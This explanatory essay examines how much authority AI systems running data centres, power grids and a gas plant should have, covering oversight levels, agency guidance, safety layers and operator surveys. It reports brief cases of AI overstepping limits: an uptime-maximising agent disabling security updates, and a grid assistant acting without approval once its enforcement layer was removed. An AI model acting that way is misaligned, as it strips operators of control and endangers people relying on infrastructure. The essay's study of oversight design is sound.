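# How much authority an AI that runs infrastructure should have over major operational changes

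## What an AI running infrastructure decides, and what counts as a significant change

Data centres, power grids, waterworks and factories rely on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, chillers, breakers and valves. AI systems now advise the people who run this equipment, and in some places control it directly. Data centres have used machine learning for more than 15 years, according to *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025), a briefing from the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres and surveys their operators. *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026) lists fault detection and predictive maintenance as the typical uses, and describes newer tools that recommend a remedy or carry one out through the control system.

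Engineers, vendors and researchers disagree about how much authority an AI that runs infrastructure should have. Some think AI should advise and people should decide. Others would let it act alone within operating limits, meaning a range of values and actions that people set in advance. A third group would give it wider authority under supervision. The disagreement is partly real, but also partly due to people having different decisions and machines in mind.

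### One decision in five steps

In an imaginary data hall, the room where a data centre keeps its servers, two separate loops of chilled water remove the heat. The second loop has a spare chiller that is normally idle. On a hot afternoon, the air entering one row of racks warms from 24 °C to 27 °C in twenty minutes.

Staff or software must observe the rise, diagnose its cause (a jammed valve, a failing fan, a heavier computing load), propose a remedy, approve it and implement it. The site's owner can assign each step to either. Software might read the sensors while a technician works out the cause. An AI might do everything up to the proposal and then wait for approval. An engineer might diagnose the cause and decide what to do, then leave the software to move fourteen valves in the right order.

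The idea that automation has separable parts goes back at least to *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which names four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate them to different degrees. The five steps split the paper's decision stage into proposing and approving, because most of the argument about AI authority is about the difference between the two. Cisco's *From signal to action*, a network supplier's account of its own product, divides the sequence differently, into sensing, diagnosing, remediating, validating and deploying, with a separate place for operators to approve what the software does. Validation gives the approver evidence but doesn't settle who the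 approver is.

According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), automating information gathering, analysis and implementation tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision itself. This may seem surprising, since implementation is the step that moves equipment. The principle is about tasks in general and was not derived from work on chillers, but it fits a data hall. Software that executes an approved valve sequence will not skip a step, but it will also execute the sequence in full if that sequence was the wrong choice.

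For the software side of a data centre, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, define five levels of authority by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. Set against the five steps, their levels come out roughly like this:

| Level | Observe | Diagnose | Propose | Approve | Implement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline analytic | People supply data | AI scores or ranks | People | People | People |
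| Copilot | People, with AI retrieving | AI and people | AI | People | People |
| Read-only investigator | AI | AI | AI | People | People |
| Supervised operator | AI | AI | AI | People, case by case | AI |
| Bounded closed loop | AI | AI | AI | People, in advance | AI |

This scheme treats skill and authority as separate. A system that can diagnose problems very well may have no authority to change anything, and so has less authority than a crude, far less capable controller that restarts one component on its own. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a governance framework on the same distinction, using a scale for what an agent can do that is separate from what an organisation permits it to do.

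Zhao and colleagues also state the rule formally. At any moment the agent may query, test, act, escalate (pass the decision to someone with more authority and wait for the answer) or stop. If it acts, it must choose from an allowed set of actions that don't require a new human decision. Gathering more evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it doesn't add actions to the allowed set. An AI that is 99% certain about the jammed valve still may not open a pipe connection if doing so is outside that set.

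Very few published systems have reached the bottom rows of the table. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, judging each by the behaviour its developers had actually evaluated. They found 14 copilots, six read-only investigators and two systems with authority to change anything, both under tight restrictions. A user study supports one of these two and interactive testbeds support the other, but neither has a controlled comparison in live operation that measures recoveries and harm. The audit covers published work up to August 2026, so it is weak evidence about what large operators run privately.

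### Which changes are significant

Back in the hall, the row is still warming, and four remedies are on the table.

The AI could lower the chilled water from 18 °C to 16 °C. This is a setpoint change, which alters the target value a controller holds but not how the equipment is arranged. It could open a valve that joins the two water loops so that the idle chiller helps cool both. This is a configuration change, which alters how equipment or software is arranged or connected. It could send half of the row's computing work to another site, which is a change of location, as is moving the servers or the whole site. Or it could raise the temperature at which the servers shut themselves down, which changes a safety limit.

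The water temperature and the shutdown temperature may each be a single number on the same screen, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Better tests are how hard the change is to reverse, how far any harm can spread, and whom the change affects outside the operating team.

Undoing a change may not reverse all its effects. One instruction returns the water to 18 °C. A rack that loses power can also be back in minutes, but its servers lose any computation that wasn't saved. Zhao and colleagues describe a faulty software release that slows a payment service. Rolling back to the earlier state removes the cause, but the incident ends only when the service and the queues downstream have returned to an acceptable state. For the hall, the practical comparison is between the time a rollback takes and the time damage takes to occur.

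Whether a change can be reversed can't be the only test of its significance. The valve between the loops closes as easily as it opens, but while it is open, a leak in one loop can drain both, and the hall lacks the separation that protected it. Harm can also spread beyond the data centre, which is connected to both electricity and information technology systems. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that infrastructures depend on one another and that these two often act as the hubs through which a failure escalates, so an AI error can cascade well past its origin.

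Operators' experience suggests that how infrastructure is arranged matters a good deal. The Uptime Institute's annual *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of respondents who had suffered an outage with real impact thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. That figure combines three causes, so it doesn't show how many outages bad configuration caused. Among 77 respondents with a significant or worse outage, 71% put the cost of their most damaging one at $100,000 or more.

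Moving computing work to another site might require consent from people outside the operations team, even if the move is easy to undo and well contained. A customer may have a contract that restricts where its data is stored, and the receiving site needs power that a grid company must supply. The operations team may have no authority to agree on their behalf, even if it is right about the engineering.

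A significant operational change is one that is hard to reverse, that alters the arrangement, location or safety limits of an installation, or that affects people outside the operating team. The definition includes arrangement, location and safety limits because they largely determine how far a fault spreads. Lowering the cooling water temperature by two degrees normally meets none of these criteria. Raising the shutdown temperature meets all three, because restoring the old setting does not repair overheated hardware, the limit protects every rack, and some of the racks may belong to tenants.

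Small changes can add up to a large one. Ten half-degree steps, each trivial and reversible, can change the water temperature by five degrees. Operating limits guard against this if they cap the total change as well as each step.

Who applies the tests also matters. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that asks for approval only when an action is consequential, but leaves open how to detect consequential actions that the user did not specify beforehand. If the AI sorts the changes itself, its authority depends on its own judgement of what is serious. The allowed set of Zhao and colleagues avoids this by default, because it excludes any action that nobody has considered, but it also delays harmless new actions.

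### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on oversight use three similar phrases for quite different arrangements.

With a human in the loop, an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. TechTarget's *AI operating models*, a guide for IT managers, gives the example of an AI that recommends shutting down a rack to save energy and must wait for engineers to agree. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can interrupt or override it. In the guide's example, software redistributes workloads during congestion while operators monitor it on dashboards. Sharma and Pursiainen treat the distinction between these two arrangements as the crucial one, and they seem right to, because an operator's absence would prevent the rack shutdown but not the workload changes.

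With a human in command, people set the goals, limits and escalation rules, and the AI works within them. TechTarget also gives an everyday example of this, in which a chief information officer sets a carbon target and the AI places computing work to meet it. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve the term "human in command" mostly for crises and disaster recovery, where the trade-offs call for political and legal accountability. The two uses are compatible if "in command" describes who writes the rules. It can then be combined with either of the other arrangements. For example, the hall's chief engineer could set a range of 16 °C to 20 °C for the water, let the AI adjust the temperature within it while the shift team watches, and require a signature before a person or the AI operates the valve between the loops.

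Some control happens too fast for a person to take part. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, where they accept full automation provided that safeguards in the design keep it safe. Cooling is less clear-cut. TechTarget classes automatic cooling adjustment as full automation, while Sharma and Pursiainen would keep a supervisor over steady-state operation in general. Heat builds up over minutes, so a supervisor would at least have time to act.

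Other protections matter more when an AI no longer needs a person's consent for each action. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), a history of how cloud companies run their networks, treats this change as the mark of the newest generation, in which safety depends on bounded authority, automated rollback, trust that grows by stages, and containment of the "blast radius", the part of the system that a bad action can reach. Automated rollback and containment apply the tests of reversal and spread, but neither protects the customer with the contract.

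### A plant controller and a language-model agent

"AI" in a control room can mean two very different machines.

A plant controller is a model that engineers train on data from one facility. It takes in readings such as flow speeds, compressor states and temperatures, and outputs values for a short list of setpoints. Smolaks notes that cooling suits established, non-generative models of this kind because dozens of variables interact and the software can track their combined effect. Examples include Google's controller for its own cooling plants and the product of Vigilent, an American company that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008. By its own account, Vigilent has never caused an outage, which it credits to fail-safes that restore full cooling if the AI has a problem. Such fail-safes are possible because this equipment has a safe state that a simple device can force.

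An AI agent pursues a task through a series of its own actions, using tools such as software commands or control interfaces. Today's agents mostly run on a large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text and works in text. In *Agentic AI shows promise — but also carries risk*, O'Brien (2025) describes how an agent works in a data centre. It takes in sensor data and documents, reasons about them with the language model, sends commands to other software, and uses the results in later decisions. The agent can read a maintenance log, look up answers in a vendor's manual or draft a plan in plain English. It can also state falsehoods confidently, which O'Brien gives as one reason to set strict limits and test away from live equipment.

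The plant controller cannot propose joining the loops or relocating the work, because it was built without those outputs. A language-model agent can propose anything it can describe, and what it can do depends on the tools and permissions people give it. A long record of adjusting water temperature well is therefore weak evidence for letting an agent reconfigure pipes. Likewise, an agent's blunder with a database is weak evidence about a cooling model that never had access to one.

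People who favour letting AI act within fixed limits are often thinking of controllers, while people who worry about AI with wide powers are usually thinking of agents, so both can be right. Products are also starting to combine the two. Donnellan and colleagues report that some of the largest makers of data-centre management software are adding language models to their suites. If an agent used a plant controller as one of its tools, operators would need to decide separately how much authority each should have.

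### What operators allow today

In an online survey in April and May 2026, Uptime asked data centre owners and operators for which purposes they would allow AI to make operational decisions, assuming it was adequately trained on historical data. Respondents could choose more than one. Of the 613 who answered, 71% would allow it for analysing sensor data and alarms, 65% for predictive maintenance, and 55% for writing operating procedures. Fewer would allow it for controlling equipment, such as setpoints within predefined ranges (31%), staffing and shifts (24%), or configuration changes to mechanical and electrical equipment (16%). Nine percent would allow none of these.

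The order follows the tests for a significant change fairly closely, with readiness falling as decisions get closer to the physical arrangement of the plant. The shifts since 2025, when 630 people answered, deserve less weight. Setpoint control fell from 35% to 31%, and configuration changes rose from 14% to 16%. Both differences would be within the margin of error (about five and four points respectively) even if the samples were random, and they were not, because respondents chose to take part. Trust fell for three of the six uses, rose for two and stayed the same for one, so it did not decline across most uses, as Donnellan and colleagues write it did.

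Respondents were also answering partly in the abstract. The survey did not specify a type of AI, so one person may have pictured a cooling model and another a chatbot. In September 2025, Smolaks could find no product that made fully automatic configuration changes, so the 16% who welcomed such changes had probably never seen one. The wording of the question also matters. Weinschenk's *Building trust* (2024) reports that 42% of respondents to Uptime's 2024 survey would not trust an adequately trained AI to make operational decisions. A year later, when the survey listed specific uses, only 6% chose "none". The change of question is a likelier explanation for this difference than a collapse in distrust.

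A May 2026 survey by the analyst firm theCUBE Research appears to show an industry more willing to let AI act on its own. Its analyst Bob Laliberte asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in networking decisions, and TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports the results. Of those surveyed, 1.2% used it only for alerts, 10% only for recommendations, 60% for recommendations with automation that a person triggers, and 28.5% for autonomous actions. Laliberte says the figure for autonomous actions was usually about 20% in earlier rounds. Even so, 59.7% named trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and grow comfortable with it, as the biggest barrier to going further.

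Laliberte's 28.5% and Uptime's 16% or 31% don't show that practice has overtaken opinion, because the two surveys covered different people and different questions. Uptime asked people who own and run data centres, many of whom look after power and cooling, what they would allow. Laliberte asked IT staff what they already do on networks, where a bad route can often be withdrawn in seconds. The same engineer could truthfully report autonomous network actions to theCUBE and tell Uptime that an AI should have no say over a breaker. Laliberte's figure also counts respondents, not decisions, so it doesn't measure how much of anyone's network runs unattended.

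The largest group in Laliberte's survey, at 60%, lets AI make recommendations, keeps approval for itself, and leaves implementation to software. Uptime asked about AI making decisions, so its survey had no option for operators willing to let AI prepare a configuration change for an engineer to approve.

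## The case for letting AI advise while people decide

On the most cautious of the three views, an AI may read every sensor, diagnose faults and recommend fixes, but a person decides every change to critical equipment. In the imaginary data hall, the AI could work out that a valve has jammed and recommend joining the two water loops, but the loops would stay separate until an engineer agreed.

The rule restricts AI but not ordinary automation. A thermostat can still start a fan, and a protective relay can still trip a breaker in milliseconds, because engineers can list in advance everything such a device will do. No one has to turn valves by hand either, since conventional software can run a sequence that an engineer has approved.

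### What the security agencies recommend

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued for something close to this view in December 2025, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It wrote the voluntary guide with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

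The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" (OT means operational technology), because the models can produce plausible falsehoods. By safety the agencies mean preventing physical harm to people and property. In the hall, that would cover the temperature at which the servers shut themselves down, but not obviously the lowering of the chilled water from 18 °C to 16 °C.

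For other decisions, the agencies' advice depends on what the AI can control. If it only makes recommendations, they suggest putting these through the site's existing management of change, the formal procedure for assessing, approving and recording a change before it is made. A proposal from the AI to join the loops would then get the same scrutiny as one from a contractor. This approach is attractive because the site needs no new institution and the reviewers already know the plant.

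The agencies do not forbid AI from controlling equipment directly, but they advise limiting what it does without a human in the loop. Where an AI is changing control logic (the instructions that determine how equipment responds), they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement. For example, the hall's AI might adjust the water by itself until a second thermometer gave a different reading from the first, and then have to wait for a person. The agencies' list of established and potential uses includes small predictive models in local controllers that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. They also want operators to set performance thresholds below which the plant falls back to control without AI.

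By default, the guide has people make the decisions in critical operations, but it also allows active AI control with points where a person can step in. Citing it as a ban on AI control is therefore a misreading.

### Why a person should decide

The agencies' first reason is that when an AI acts directly on equipment, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. If a temperature sensor in the hall stuck at a low reading, an AI in control would keep reducing the cooling. An AI that only advised would recommend the same mistake, but an engineer standing in a hot aisle could object. CISA and its partners want sites to train staff to check AI outputs against vibration readings, voltages or their own senses.

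AI decisions are also hard to audit. Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same inputs can produce different answers, and an investigator may be unable to replay the decision that flooded a room. The agencies call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. Human reasoning isn't transparent either, but a change record identifies the person responsible, so an investigator can question them.

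The third reason, loss of skill, supports the position less than it seems to. Operators who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment manually, which they will need to do when the AI fails. But taking advice from AI can erode skill too. An engineer who approves 500 correct diagnoses in a row gets little practice at diagnosis. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, also makes it tempting to stop trying. Making the decisions keeps people in practice only if they work on the problem before accepting the AI's answer.

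Finally, the agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use. If the hall's chief engineer must answer for a burst pipe, she should have had the chance to refuse the change that burst it. This is a claim about how a plant should be run, separate from what the law requires.

All four reasons are expert judgements. The agencies don't estimate how often an AI in control has made a fault worse, or how often a human reviewer has caught one, so readers can't tell from the guide how much human review improves safety.

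### Guidance on AI agents since then

Six of the nine agencies have since written about AI agents specifically, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NSA announced on 30 April 2026. This guidance is stricter. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and require a person's approval before high-impact actions. In one of its examples, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they cause reboots.

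The agencies also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, criteria that largely match the tests for a significant operational change.

In this guidance, the agencies recommend expanding an agent's autonomy in phases and cutting it back after failures. The guidance is mainly about information technology. It refers readers to the December guide for governing AI in operational technology, and that guide is more relevant to equipment such as pumps and breakers.

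The Australian Signals Directorate repeated the advice about lower-risk uses and human approval in a notice on 24 July 2026. After an agent took an unexpected action, the directorate again recommended a human in the loop in a notice on 11 August. CISA and the NSA led another publication in October 2026, but it doesn't replace the advice to operators. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as voluntary guidance for AI developers on securing their test environments.

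### Data out, no standing access in

A site can build the advisory role into its network, so that it doesn't depend on the AI following a rule. The December guide favours designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI no persistent access back in. In the hall, this could work as follows:

1. The control system copies temperatures, flows and alarms to a server at the edge of its network.
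2. That server pushes the copies to a staging area outside, where the operator can log and inspect them.
3. The AI reads the copies and sends a recommendation to an engineer's screen.
4. If the engineer agrees, she enters the change from inside the control network, under the site's usual procedure.

The arrangement protects against attackers as well as bad advice. Someone who takes over the AI gets a copy of the data and can send the engineer misleading recommendations, but cannot use the AI to operate the valves. An approval rule in software is weaker because one wrong permission can disable it. The exported data still needs protection, since network diagrams and process readings would help an attacker plan.

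This approach has drawbacks. The AI sees only what the control system exports, so if a diagnosis depends on a reading that nobody thought to include, a person has to fetch it. The strict version also prevents the AI from starting a valve sequence that the engineer has already approved, because it has no path for sending commands into the control system. A site that wants the AI to act once an engineer presses a button to approve has to open a narrow path for those commands and guard it. The agencies prefer one-way designs but don't require them.

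*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates the AI from the equipment differently. The paper is a tutorial by a network engineer, writing in a personal capacity, on how regions and operators can keep control of the data centres, networks and energy systems that AI depends on. In its design, agents decide what to do but can't act on the equipment directly. A digital twin (a simulation that tracks a real installation) tests each decision, and separate execution systems carry it out within set constraints.

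Cruzes considers automation and closed-loop control, in which software measures, acts and measures again, essential for operating infrastructure whose computing, cooling and power are tightly coupled. His design fits the advisory position only if an operator adds a step for human approval between simulation and execution. The simulation can't replace that approval, because it might predict that joining the water loops would cool the row but leave out the tenant whose contract requires the loops to stay separate.

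### Advice in the grid control room

Some electricity control rooms already work this way. The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions to plan for congestion a day ahead. A line is congested when the expected flow of power exceeds what it can safely carry. Operators can pay power stations to change their output or, much more cheaply, reconfigure the grid by switching connections so that power takes another route. Congestion that operators handle badly can cause a blackout, so this is a serious test of the advisory approach.

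The AI is useful here because there are so many options to search. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project of NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, found that manually choosing the best switching actions gets more complex when operators combine two or three. With 100 possible actions, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Software can search these, and a person can then study the best few.

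Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, expected the software to find remedies that operators had not used before, reduce the cost of congestion and shorten response times. The tool only recommends actions, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes it as AI assistance under full human control. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) credits it with showing that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. The evidence seems to be TenneT's own, and six of the ten people who wrote the GridOptions paper work there. The figure measures how good the strategies are, not whether operators choose better with the tool than the tool would alone.

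Language models can fill the same advisory role. GAIA, a model for power dispatch, leaves final decisions to human dispatchers, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026). *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes in more detail how such an assistant can work and reports a test of one on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid.

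An operator asks the assistant a question in plain language. The model picks an analysis tool from an approved list and fills in the inputs, and conventional software does the calculation. Between the two sits a layer of software that the model can't bypass. It enforces four rules:

- Only tools on the list may run.
- No run may exceed its allowance of steps.
- Any action that would alter the system, send a notification or start an outside process must wait for the operator's approval.
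- Every number in the answer must come from the calculation and not from the model.

Each approval works once, for one user, session, tool and set of inputs. Consent to open one breaker can't authorise opening another.

The team gave the assistant 118 tasks, including some designed to trick it. Over 590 runs, the main model chose the right tool 96.5% of the time and completed the task 93.7% of the time. In a separate study of 1,416 runs with four language models, no run broke any of the four rules. The checks added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request. When the layer was removed, the main model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that called for it. This is less alarming than it sounds, since the layer was what made the model wait, but it shows that the model did not provide the protection itself.

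About one run in sixteen failed, so the operator will sometimes see a poor answer. The benchmark doesn't measure how well she decides, or whether she would notice a poor answer at four in the morning.

Some who favor this approach still want AI to do more than recommend. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* argues that tools like GridOptions give advice in one direction, while good decisions under uncertainty need an exchange in which the operator and the AI learn from each other. Such an exchange would improve the advice while leaving the decision with the operator. NESO found no tool that yet handled thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale, which suggests that giving AI authority over grid switching would be premature.

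### Whether the extra work is worth it

The main objection is that carrying out advice by hand is slow and laborious, as Google's operators found with the cooling recommendations that its software gave them from 2016. Defenders reply that the extra time and work are acceptable where errors are severe. The agency guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* takes this position, and advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature.

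A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when human review is worth its cost. Suppose an engineer's time to review a proposal costs $50, one proposal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and the engineer catches half of the bad ones. Review then stops one bad change in every 2,000 proposals, at a cost of $100,000. It pays for itself if a bad change costs more than $100,000 on average.

Some changes could probably cause losses above that break-even point. Most of the worst outages that operators reported to Uptime cost more than that, and raising the shutdown temperature for a whole hall could cause an outage of that size. Lowering the water temperature by two degrees almost certainly couldn't. The break-even point depends on how good the reviewer is, and rises to $500,000 if the engineer catches only one bad proposal in ten.

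Delay can also do harm, but often only a little. If the air entering the hall's warm row keeps rising from 27 °C at the same rate, and the servers shut down at 35 °C, the engineer has about 53 minutes to decide whether to join the loops. TenneT's operators, planning a day ahead, have much longer.

The reply is much less convincing for routine adjustments. Swissgrid (2026), which runs the Swiss transmission grid, lets an AI tool choose and activate balancing energy automatically while its operators keep an overview. Cooling can also involve many small decisions. If the hall's AI proposed a new water temperature every five minutes, the engineer would have to review 288 proposals a day. At $50 per review, this would cost $14,400 a day, mostly to prevent errors that a single instruction could reverse.

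## The case for letting AI act within fixed limits

The engineer could approve a range of water temperatures once instead of reviewing 288 temperatures a day. Under this arrangement, an AI acts alone within operating limits that people set and it cannot change, and it needs a person's approval for anything outside them. In the imaginary data hall, the AI could set the chilled water anywhere between 16 °C and 20 °C, changing it by at most half a degree every five minutes. It would have to ask before cooling the water to 15 °C or opening the valve between the two loops.

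Supporters of this view can doubt the AI's judgement as long as they believe people can choose limits within which even a bad decision does little harm. If they can, the AI's skill determines how much energy the data hall saves but has little effect on its safety. But only 31% of the operators Uptime surveyed in 2026 would let AI control equipment within predefined ranges.

### From advice to control at Google

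The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2014 Google began using machine learning to run them more efficiently, and researchers from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, later joined the work. Machine learning suits the problem because equipment, weather and operating choices interact in ways that engineers' formulas often don't capture, and nobody can write a rule for every combination.

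*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version, which only made recommendations. The team trained neural networks, models that learn patterns from examples, on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.20, every 100 units of energy for computing require another 20 for cooling, electrical losses and other overheads. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could avoid recommendations that saved energy by breaking an operating limit.

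Evans and Gao reported that a test at a live data centre cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced the PUE overhead by 15%. In the example above, that would bring the 20 units down to 17. Their graph covers one typical day, and PUE falls when the recommendations begin and rises again when they stop. The graph is good evidence that the software had an effect, but weak evidence of the savings over a whole year. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) also notes that the claim has been criticised for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

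The operators learned from the AI's advice, for example to spread the cooling load across more machines rather than fewer. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found the advice took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. A button that applied approved advice would have removed some of that work, but if the best settings change every few minutes, someone would have to keep pressing it. In August 2018 Google announced that its AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision.

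### One five-minute cycle

As Gamble and Gao describe it, the system repeated the same cycle every five minutes:

1. The AI, which ran in the cloud, took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI searched for the actions that would use the least energy.
4. It eliminated any action that it was not confident was a good one.
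5. It checked the best remaining actions against a list of safety constraints that the operators had written.
6. The data centre's local control system checked the instructions again, against its own constraints, and then carried them out.

If the AI violated a safety constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then took over without a sudden jump in settings.

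The elimination of low-confidence actions is easiest to follow in a successor system with a similar algorithm, which Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, document in detail. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they received the data. When the ten disagree about an action, the AI has probably had little experience of anything like it. The controller therefore kept an action only if

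predicted value + spread ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the air entering the racks must stay at or below 27 °C. An action with a prediction of 26 °C and a spread of 0.5 °C passes, because the sum is 26.5 °C. With a spread of 1.5 °C, the same prediction fails.

This method works only if the networks give different answers when they are wrong. Ten networks trained on data from one faulty sensor can all give the same wrong answer, which is a good reason to have the local check as well.

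About one time in twenty, the successor also chose an action that looked promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. Operators who allow such experiments should set limits within which every permitted action is tolerable.

### How much it saved

Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency gains grew from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the energy used per unit of cooling with the plants' performance before AI control, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of the gain. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

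The 30% saving from direct control can't be compared directly with the 40% from advice, because the two were measured differently and at different sites. Google had also kept the AI within a narrow range, accepting smaller savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to test the successor more strictly at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the chillers on alternate days. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though the team had tuned the conventional controller beforehand.

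*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. Savings this large look achievable, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators in assessing their own sites.

There is less evidence on safety. Gamble and Gao call their system safe and dependable, but don't say how often it broke a constraint or fell back to the old rules. Luo and colleagues found that their AI met its temperature and pressure limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

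It is unclear whether Google still runs the 2018 system or ever widened the limits. Jim Gao co-wrote both of Google's announcements. He now heads Phaidra, which makes autonomous control systems for data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' short profile *Jim Gao*. Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* presents the Google project as the company's origin and repeats the 40% figure.

### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

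A more recent deployment involves a more dangerous process. In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that its AI was controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant (Yokogawa, 2025). This process washes natural gas with an amine solution, which absorbs carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide. Steam then heats the solution to drive off these gases, so the plant can reuse it. Too little amine or steam leaves the natural gas contaminated, and too much wastes energy.

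The programs Yokogawa calls AI agents are closer to plant controllers than to language-model agents. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and reward. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. It introduced them in three phases, until they controlled the core of the removal unit. Their authority covers only that unit, and the announcement gives no numerical limits.

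Initial results were a 10–15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, a steadier process and far less manual intervention by operators. Yokogawa, the supplier, reported these figures while the evaluation was still under way, and didn't explain in the announcement what it had compared them with. The drop in manual intervention may mean that the process needs less correction, but it also means that operators get less practice at correcting it.

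### Why engineers can verify a simple safety layer

Nobody can test a learned controller in every situation. Luo and colleagues' controller took in 50 measurements. Even if each could have only ten values, there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations to test. They also retrained the controller every day, so a test on Monday would not fully cover Tuesday's version. Engineers can't count on spotting a bad controller from its training either, since Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that these algorithms can settle on inferior behaviour with no diagnostic sign.

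A safety layer between the AI and the equipment can be simple enough to check completely. Suppose the AI requests a water temperature *r*, and the layer passes on a setpoint *s*:

*s* = min(max(*r*, 16), 20)

A software layer can check each temperature the AI requests and keep the setpoint between 16 °C and 20 °C. If the request is below 16 °C, the layer sends 16. If it is above 20 °C, the layer sends 20. Otherwise it sends the request unchanged. These three cases cover every possible number, so the setpoint stays in range however the AI chose its request. An engineer can prove this without knowing anything about neural networks. She must also confirm that the layer rejects missing or garbled requests and that the AI has no permission to edit either limit.

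The proof covers the AI's command but not its result. For example, a setpoint of 18 °C won't keep a row of servers cool if a valve has jammed. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction. They could guarantee limits on actions but not on outcomes, because outcomes depend on weather and other things outside the AI's control.

To keep the servers from overheating, the safety layer needs its own thermometer, a temperature at which it takes over (the trip point), and a fallback such as full conventional cooling. The trip point must leave time for the fallback to work. Air entering the hall's warm row heats up by 0.15 °C a minute. If full cooling takes ten minutes to have an effect, the air will warm by another 1.5 °C after the trip. A trip point of 33 °C would therefore give a peak of 34.5 °C, just below the 35 °C at which the servers shut down. This guarantee depends on the assumed heating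 rate, which engineers can measure.

Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, that discusses non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Google's local check and the existing safety functions at Fadhili follow this pattern. Google's cloud check is probably less independent, because a fault in the AI's software could affect it too.

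Research on data center cooling offers some support for correcting an AI's actions from outside. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected after it chose them. It broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that had learned only from penalties for breaking them. Because the imitation learning may also have helped, the correction may not account for all of the improvement. The review also concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms.

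### When the limits are wrong

A safety layer enforces whatever limits people give it. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but struggled to list every constraint in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on outcomes. Some conflicted, so at times the AI had no permitted action and returned control to the conventional system. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too.

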